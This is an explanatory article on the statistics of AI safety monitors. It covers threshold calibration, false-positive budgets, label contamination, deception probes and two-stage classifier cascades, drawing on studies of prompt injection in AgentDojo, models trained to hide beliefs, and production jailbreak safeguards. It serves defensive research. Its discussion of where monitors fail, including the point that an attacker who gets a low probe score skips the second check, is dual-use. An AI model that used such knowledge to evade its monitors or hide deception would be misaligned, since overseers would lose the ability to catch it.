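A threshold can exceed its false-positive budget even if the developer counts in the right unit and allows for sampling error. Gao found this with monitors for AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests tool-using agents against prompt injection. In these attacks, the attacker hides instructions in the text a tool returns.

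The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The main probe read activations from one of the model's middle layers, just after the agent received a tool result containing an injected instruction, to predict whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. Gao compared the probe with a monitor that used only the visible text and with a combination of the two.

Each test case had ten attempts, with randomness in the model's output. A case counted as a false alarm if at least one attempt scored above the threshold when the agent did not carry out the attacker's goal. Gao fixed the probes and thresholds before generating the test data and used different user tasks for calibration and testing.

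Calibration used 100 negative cases. For a 10% budget, the threshold was the fifth-highest of their scores, which gave a 95% upper limit of 8.9% on the FPR. Of the 75 negative cases in the test set, the activation probe flagged 14 (18.7%) and the other two monitors each flagged 15 (20.0%). The exact 95% confidence intervals are 10.6% to 29.3% for the probe and 11.7% to 30.8% for each of the other monitors, so both intervals are entirely above the 10% budget.

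Gao also checked whether an unlucky threshold could explain the result. If calibration and test cases come from the same distribution, the true FPR of a threshold set at the fifth-highest of 100 scores follows a Beta(5, 96) distribution, with a mean of about 5%. The number of false alarms among 75 new cases then follows a beta-binomial distribution, which allows for chance in both the threshold and the test. The expected number is about 3.7, and the probability of 14 or more is 0.17%. A difference between the calibration and test cases is therefore a much better explanation than chance.

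The check doesn't show what the difference was. Since the text-only monitor had the same problem, the cause is probably not specific to activations. The scores also didn't simply rise uniformly. The activation probe flagged none of the 75 negative cases at its threshold for a 5% budget, which was the second-highest calibration score. So all 14 false alarms at the lower threshold came from cases that scored above the fifth-highest calibration score but no higher than the second-highest. A secondary probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had no false alarms at either threshold.

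The false-positive rate (FPR) may also depend on the application. AgentDojo groups its tasks into suites, one of which simulates the workplace chat program Slack. At the 5% budget, the text-only monitor flagged two harmless cases, both in the Slack suite, so its FPR was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on Slack cases. If Slack cases made up half of the harmless cases and the FPRs for Slack and non-Slack cases stayed the same, the overall FPR would be 7.1%. However, two flagged cases are too few to estimate the Slack rate precisely.

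The test covers one small model, one kind of attack and four suites. It had 38 positive cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance. The excess also depends on counting ten attempts. When Gao counted only the first attempt, the first three or the first five, and set new thresholds for each, the text-only and combined monitors had FPRs of 8.8% to 12.7% at the 10% budget. These comparisons used even smaller samples, and Gao made them after seeing the main result. The experiment is good evidence that a certified threshold can fail on new tasks, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

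### Positives hidden among the negatives

Some apparent false alarms are real positives with the wrong label. Suppose a share ε of the supposed negatives are really positive, and the probe catches them as often as it catches other positives. Then

measured FPR = (1 − ε)·FPR + ε·TPR

The mixture formula also applies here, with hidden positives as one of the kinds. For a probe with a TPR of 90% and a true FPR of 1%, a contamination of 1% raises the measured FPR to 1.9%. If the true FPR is 0.1%, the same contamination raises it to 1.0%, ten times the true rate, so better probes need more careful labelling.

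Hidden positives have the opposite effect on the true FPR when they are in the threshold-setting data. They tend to score high, so they push up the quantile that the developer uses as the threshold. Fewer harmless inputs then exceed it in use, and so do fewer attacks. The next table uses the bell-curve probe, with negatives centred on 0 and positives on 2, and a budget of 1%:

| Hidden positives among the "negatives" | Threshold | True FPR | TPR |
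|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.33 | 1.00% | 37% |
| 1% | 2.46 | 0.69% | 32% |
| 2% | 2.60 | 0.46% | 27% |
| 5% | 2.95 | 0.16% | 17% |

Contamination of 5% cuts the detection rate by more than half. The developer would see nothing wrong, because exactly 1% of the supposed negatives score above the threshold in every row.

Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, give an example with the same two bell curves, a 5% false-positive limit and 15% contamination. The threshold rises to 2.52, where the true FPR is 0.6% and the TPR is 30%, compared with 64% at the correct threshold. They also simulate the stricter order-statistic rule on samples of 200 to 2,000 contaminated examples, and the true error rate is far below its target at every sample size.

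A developer who knows the contamination rate can allow for it when setting the threshold. With 1% contamination and a 1% budget, about 1.4% of the supposed negatives should exceed the threshold (0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 37%). Yao and colleagues develop a version of this correction that keeps the guarantee on the error rate, provided the contamination estimate is no higher than the true rate. An overestimate would lower the threshold too far. If the data in this example were clean, letting 1.4% of them exceed the threshold would break the 1% budget. Yao and colleagues found that even an estimate that is right on average is not safe enough, because it will sometimes be too high.

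With more than two classes, ignoring wrong labels can make thresholds either too conservative or not conservative enough. Both happened in simulations in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026).

Unlabelled traffic can supply the negatives if attacks are rare enough. At a base rate of 0.1% and a false-positive budget of 1%, the attacks mixed in barely matter. Even with a budget of 0.1%, the bell-curve probe's TPR falls only from 13.8% to 12.9%. This no longer holds if the sample happens to include a burst of attacks.

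Wrong labels on the positives can lower the measured TPR but do not affect the FPR. Deception is especially hard to label because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. A model trained to repeat a falsehood may have come to believe it, or may just have learned the words, so a probe that gives its answers a low score may be right.

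### Deception probes that flag honest text

Other false alarms are real errors. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a common kind of deception probe on Gemma 2 9B. They trained it on factual sentences presented as the model's own answers, each shown once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learned to distinguish the two instructions from the model's activations.

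This probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson who was told to protect the company's reputation and was asked about known software problems with the 737 MAX. A second probe, trained with instructions about outright lies, correctly scored the same answer as honest.

On one part of the MASK honesty benchmark, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Changing the threshold cannot correct how the probe ranks examples. The best specialised probe reached 0.697, though Natarajan and colleagues selected it using its score on the same data.

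They suggest that the standard probe may respond to truthful answers that go against the role the model is playing. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) offers another possible explanation. Probes trained on a narrow set of contrasting examples appear to rely partly on style, such as hedging, shorter answers and a different register, so a cautious or terse honest answer could score high for deception. In that study, probes trained on more varied data generalised better.

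Natarajan and colleagues give examples of the problem with fiction and role-play but no measured FPR, so we don't know how large the problem is. The examples still show why the choice of negatives matters. A threshold set on everyday instructions and answers could work well at first but produce more false alarms when users start asking for stories.

Cooney and colleagues provide broader evidence that the performance of deception detectors depends on the setting. They trained 13 models to hide a belief, such as the user's gender, and checked the belief in the models' written reasoning. Three detectors that did not read this reasoning, two of them activation probes, had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models were told to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the share of positives, and the checks make mislabelled lies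 less likely, so the activations that accompany lies or honest answers had probably changed. The balanced accuracies alone don't show how much of the drop came from extra false alarms.

### Finding the cause

An operator often notices a problem when the alarm rate rises. Either more attacks or a higher false-positive rate could cause the rise, and reading a random sample of the alarms usually shows which.

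The mean-pooled probe has an FPR of 1.15% in traffic with 1% hard negatives. If its alarm rate rises to 3% because of attacks alone, attacks must make up about 2.2% of traffic, and about 62% of the alarms are real. If instead the FPR has risen and the base rate is still 0.1%, only about 3% of the alarms are real. Reviewers can tell these cases apart by checking a few dozen alarms, provided they can recognise an attack.

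If most of the alarms are false, the following steps narrow down the cause:

1. **Hold the probe and threshold fixed.** Run the monitor on a stored set of inputs and compare the scores with the old ones. If the same inputs get different scores, someone has changed the model, the preprocessing or the pooling rule, and the traffic may be innocent.
2. **Count in the same unit as before.** If the original FPR was per turn, calculate the new one per turn as well. Check whether prompts have become longer or agents now make more attempts.
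3. **Allow for chance in both measurements.** A threshold set on 100 negatives has an uncertain FPR even without any change in traffic. Gao's beta-binomial calculation accounts for this.
4. **Check the labels of the supposed false alarms.** Reviewers should not see the probe's scores, which might influence them. Hidden positives belong in the TPR, and the developer should remove them from the threshold-setting data too. That requires checking high-scoring examples there as well.
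5. **Measure the FPR for each kind of negative.** Put the old rates and the new mix into the mixture formula, and compare the result with the observed FPR.
6. **Compare score distributions within each class.** Do this separately for each kind of negative, and look closely at the scores near the threshold.

As an example of the fifth step, suppose reviewers find that hard negatives have risen from 1% to 10% of harmless prompts. At the old rates of 1.05% for ordinary prompts and 11.41% for hard negatives, the expected FPR is 2.1%. If the observed FPR is 3.0%, the changed mix explains about half of the increase. The rest must come from a higher FPR on one or both kinds of prompt. If hard negatives still have an FPR of 11.41%, the rate on ordinary prompts must have roughly doubled, to 2.1%. The operator would then look for a new group within the ordinary prompts, such as very long ones.

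The last step needs labels because a histogram of all scores changes whenever the base rate does. If positives become more common, a larger share of the scores will be high, even if the score distribution within each class stays the same.

A general test of whether two distributions differ can miss a change that affects only the highest 1% of scores. Comparing the share of negatives above several thresholds is more useful. In Gao's test, the activation probe produced no excess false alarms at the 5% threshold but a large excess at the 10% threshold, so checking only the 5% threshold would have missed the problem.

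If the mix of negatives has changed and seems likely to stay that way, the operator can set a new threshold on recent negatives. This brings false alarms back within the limit, but if the threshold has to rise, the TPR falls. If the probe scores one group of harmless inputs as high as real attacks, a new threshold cannot separate them, and the developer needs to add that group to the training data or use a different probe.

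## How a second check changes the base rate and the precision

A two-stage monitor, or cascade, runs a low-compute probe on every input and sends some inputs to a slower check that takes more compute or labor, such as a language model or a human reviewer. If the probe sends on its highest-scoring inputs, attacks are more common among them than in the overall traffic. The second check therefore works at a higher base rate, which raises its precision.

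### Two stages at a base rate of 0.1%

Suppose a million prompts include 1,000 attacks. The first stage has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and the second has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%.

| | Attacks | Harmless prompts | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Passed on by the first stage | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Flagged by both stages | 810 | 500 | 62% |
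| Flagged by the second stage used alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

The first stage passes on 5.1% of the traffic. With both stages, precision is 62% and recall is 81%. The second stage alone would have 90% recall but only 8% precision. In the odds form of the precision formula, each stage multiplies the odds by its TPR / FPR, so the two stages raise the odds from 1/999 to 1/999 × 18 × 90, or 1.62 to 1.

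An operator could also raise precision by using the second stage alone with a stricter threshold. If its scores for attacks and non-attacks follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that allows 500 false alarms would catch about 620 attacks. The cascade catches 810 with the same number of false alarms because it combines evidence from two sources.

The second stage can't recover an attack that the first stage let through, so developers usually give the first stage a low threshold. If the first stage had a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 20%, the cascade would catch 891 attacks. But the first stage would send 20% of the traffic to the second, and the cascade would raise about 2,000 false alarms, which lowers precision to 31%. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that an FPR of 20% to 40% could be reasonable when a flag only triggers further analysis. With an FPR in that range and a base rate of 0.1%,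 attacks would make up at most 0.5% of the traffic reaching the second stage, even if the first stage caught every attack.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

This calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors within each class. If both stages flag the same harmless prompts, the second stage has a higher FPR on the prompts it receives than on ordinary traffic. The next table keeps the number of attacks caught at 810 and changes only that FPR.

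| Second-stage FPR on harmless prompts passed on | False alarms per million prompts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 500 | 62% |
| 2% | 999 | 45% |
| 5% | 2,498 | 24% |
| 10% | 4,995 | 14% |
| 20% (complete overlap) | 9,990 | 7.5% |

In the last row, the first stage forwards every harmless prompt that the second stage would flag. The cascade saves computation but removes none of the second stage's false alarms.

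Recall is higher when the two stages miss the same attacks (90%) than when they miss entirely different ones (80%).

Production figures from Anthropic suggest that two checks can share many of their false alarms. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a single classifier and a two-stage cascade to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the single classifier and the cascade's second stage to each flag 0.1% of a public chat dataset when used alone. The cascade's first stage passed on about 10% of traffic. If the two stages flagged harmless traffic independently, the cascade would have refused about a tenth as much as the single classifier. In production, the single classifier refused 0.038% of traffic and the cascade refused 0.036%.

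The comparison is imperfect because the cascade's second stage came from a newer model and some refusals may have been correct. Still, the two rates are hard to reconcile with independent errors. Both stages were language models that Anthropic fine-tuned with the same pipeline, so they could plausibly make the same mistakes.

A probe may agree less with a language model than two language models do with each other. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found a lower rank correlation between a probe and a small external classifier than between two external classifiers, using about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. Because these were attempted attacks, the result is better evidence about misses than about false alarms on ordinary traffic, which matter more for precision.

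### Testing the second stage on the inputs it will receive

A balanced benchmark has the wrong share of attacks for testing the second stage, because only 1.8% of the inputs that reach this stage in the example are attacks. The second stage's precision would be 99% on the benchmark but 62% in use.

The benchmark's negatives are likely to be wrong too. Take two monitors from the earlier table of false-alarm rates by Kramár and colleagues: the mean-pooled linear probe (1.05% on ordinary short prompts, 11.41% on hard negatives) as the first stage and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.3% and 14.09%) as the second. Suppose hard negatives make up 1% of harmless traffic. Flash's FPR then depends on which harmless prompts it receives:

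| Harmless prompts given to Flash | Share that are hard negatives | Flash's FPR |
|---|---|---|
| All harmless traffic | 1% | 0.44% |
| Those the probe passes on | 10% | 1.7% |
| A half-and-half benchmark | 50% | 7.2% |

The middle row assumes that the probe and Flash make independent errors within each kind of prompt. Even so, Flash's FPR is nearly four times as high on the prompts it receives as on all harmless traffic, because hard negatives make up a larger share of the prompts the probe flags. If particular prompts within a kind mislead both the probe and Flash, the rate will be even higher. The mix of attacks also changes, since Flash only receives those the probe caught.

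A developer can measure the relevant second-stage FPR by running the first stage on ordinary traffic and testing the second stage on the prompts it flags. With a first-stage FPR of 5%, about 6,000 harmless prompts yield the 299 flagged ones that Gao's rule requires for a 1% FPR limit on the second stage. The second-stage classifier, which takes more compute, only has to score those 299.

The first stage also changes how the second stage's scores should be corrected for the base rate. If the second stage is calibrated on balanced data and the two stages' errors are independent, the correction adds −4.02 to its log-odds, which corresponds to the base rate of 1.8% after the first stage. Using the traffic's base rate of 0.1% would instead add −6.91 and make the odds 18 times too low. If the errors are correlated, adding a constant is not enough, because the first stage has changed the distribution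 of inputs within each class.

### Sending on the inputs nearest the median

McKenzie and colleagues sent the inputs with probe scores nearest the median to a language model. With a budget of 10%, these are the inputs from the 45th to the 55th percentile. The monitor averages the probe's score with the language model's score for those inputs and keeps the probe's score for the rest.

In the balanced tests, the cascade had about the same mean AUROC as a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model that scored every input, even though the cascade used that model on only 40% of them. Most combinations of a probe and a language model did better than either part alone, but adding a probe to the strongest language model, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, did not improve its peak performance.

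An appendix compares selecting inputs with the highest scores, the lowest scores and scores around the median for the second check. It also compares averaging the two scores, taking the larger one and replacing the probe's score with the second score. Selecting inputs around the median and averaging the scores most consistently gave the best results. This makes sense with balanced data because, in the example with two bell curves, about 99% of the highest-scoring tenth are positives, so a second check there has little to correct.

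McKenzie and colleagues didn't test the rule on rare positives, but one can deduce what it would do. At a base rate of 0.1%, the median in the bell-curve example is at u = 0.001, almost exactly the centre of the negatives. The table compares two ways of sending on 10% of the traffic:

| Inputs sent on | Share of all positives sent on | Positives among inputs sent on |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest the median | 1.4% | 0.014% |
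| Highest scores | 76% | 0.76% |

Among the inputs that median routing sends to the second check, the base rate is about a seventh of the rate in all traffic. To include half the positives, it would have to send about 95% of the traffic. The monitor could still catch high-scoring attacks from the probe's score alone, but high-scoring harmless inputs would also skip the second check, so precision would be close to that of the probe alone.

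McKenzie and colleagues say in the same appendix that they wouldn't recommend this routing in a deployed system. They expect a real monitor to flag high-stakes inputs for further processing, which is closer to sending on the highest-scoring inputs. Their comparison therefore doesn't show that median routing is better for rare positives.

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) reports other problems with the rule on four of the same balanced datasets. The rule needs a whole batch of inputs before it can rank them, and it misses inputs on which the probe is confidently wrong. In one example, a user asked how to damage someone's car and the assistant explained how to puncture a tyre. The probe scored the exchange as low-stakes, too far from the median for the rule to send it to the second model, which would have classified it correctly. In another case, the probe correctly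 scored a harmless wrist-scan report, but the rule sent it on and the second model got it wrong.

Their alternative trains a second probe to predict how much an expert model would improve the score:

benefit = expert's probability for the correct class − probe's probability for the correct class

The monitor calls the expert when the predicted benefit is above a threshold, so each input can be routed as it arrives. With a strong expert available for 35% of inputs, this raised AUROC by 4.0 percentage points and accuracy by 2.8 compared with median routing.

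The method would probably need changes when positives are rare. If p is the chance that an input is positive, the expected benefit of calling the expert is (2p − 1) × (expert score − probe score). When p is below one half, the benefit is above zero only if the expert would lower the score. With rare positives, the method would therefore mainly send the expert possible false alarms and seldom possible missed attacks. An operator who cares more about misses would have to weight the benefit by the harm each error does. The method's guarantee on the number of expert calls also assumes that the calibration data resemble live traffic, including its share of positives.

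### Two thresholds in the Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues used two fixed thresholds on the probe's score. The probe treats prompts at or below the lower threshold as harmless and flags those at or above the upper one. Only prompts in between go to the language model, whose decision is final. Because the thresholds are fixed scores, the range between them doesn't move towards the negatives when positives become rarer.

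To find good thresholds, they start with a monitor that sends every prompt to the language model. They then let the probe classify prompts from the top or bottom of its ranking instead, choosing at each step the end that adds the least error per language model call avoided. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe correctly classifies prompts that the language model gets wrong.

On the weighted error rate described earlier, the selected probe scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.04%. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of Flash's inference cost. The improvement in error is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap for most of the cascades and single classifiers, and Kramár and colleagues warn against reading much into their order. They also drew the curve by trying thresholds on the test data, which tends to slightly understate the lowest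 error.

In the paper's main figure, the best cascade calls Flash on 8% of prompts, but an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. The rate could differ in live traffic, where harmless prompts would trigger nearly all the calls.

The upper threshold needs care when attacks are rare, because prompts above it get no second check. At a base rate of 0.1%, an operator who wants high precision may have to either remove this threshold and send every high-scoring prompt to the language model, or set it at about 0.999, the cutoff worked out earlier for a probe trained on balanced data.

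### Anthropic's probes as a first stage

In 2025, Anthropic's *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) tested probes as the first of two stages for detecting prompts that seek help with biological weapons. The second stage was always a large fine-tuned model, which received only prompts that scored above a threshold in the first stage. The best first stages were a probe that takes the peak of a moving average over tokens and a classifier made by retraining only the large model's last layer. Each cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. When total compute had to stay below 5% of the large model's, the probe did best.

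They calculated the cost as

total cost = first-stage cost + f × second-stage cost

where f is the share of harmless prompts passed on. They left out attacks because they expected them to be a negligible share of real traffic. This choice matters if the test data are balanced. The first stage in the example above passes on 5.1% of live traffic but 47.5% of a balanced test set, so counting every test prompt would make the second stage look about nine times as expensive as it is in use.

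Some cascades did slightly better than the large model alone, even without averaging the scores. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to uncorrelated errors, which let the first stage, at a low threshold, remove many of the large model's false alarms but few of its correct detections. However, the study did not include direct attacks on these classifiers. An attacker who can get a low score from the probe does not have to fool the large model.

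The production system from 2026 did face such attacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the first stage and a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 as the second. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, about one in 110 of those passed on. The system used about an eighth as much compute as the two-stage cascade without a probe.

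For exchanges that reach the classifier, the system's final score is 0.55 times the probe's log-odds plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Bayes' rule combines independent evidence by adding log-odds, so including the probe's score in this sum uses more information than discarding it after the first stage.

At most 0.05% of exchanges were false alarms, but the precision can't be calculated because the paper doesn't report how many flagged exchanges were attacks. If one exchange in 10,000 were an attack and the system caught every attack, 20% of its flags would be correct. The paper compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for an earlier published system, but the paper's own version of that earlier design refused only 0.073%.

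Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts against the production system and five in 569,000 attempts against the cascade without a probe. With so few weaknesses found, the difference in rates could be due to chance.
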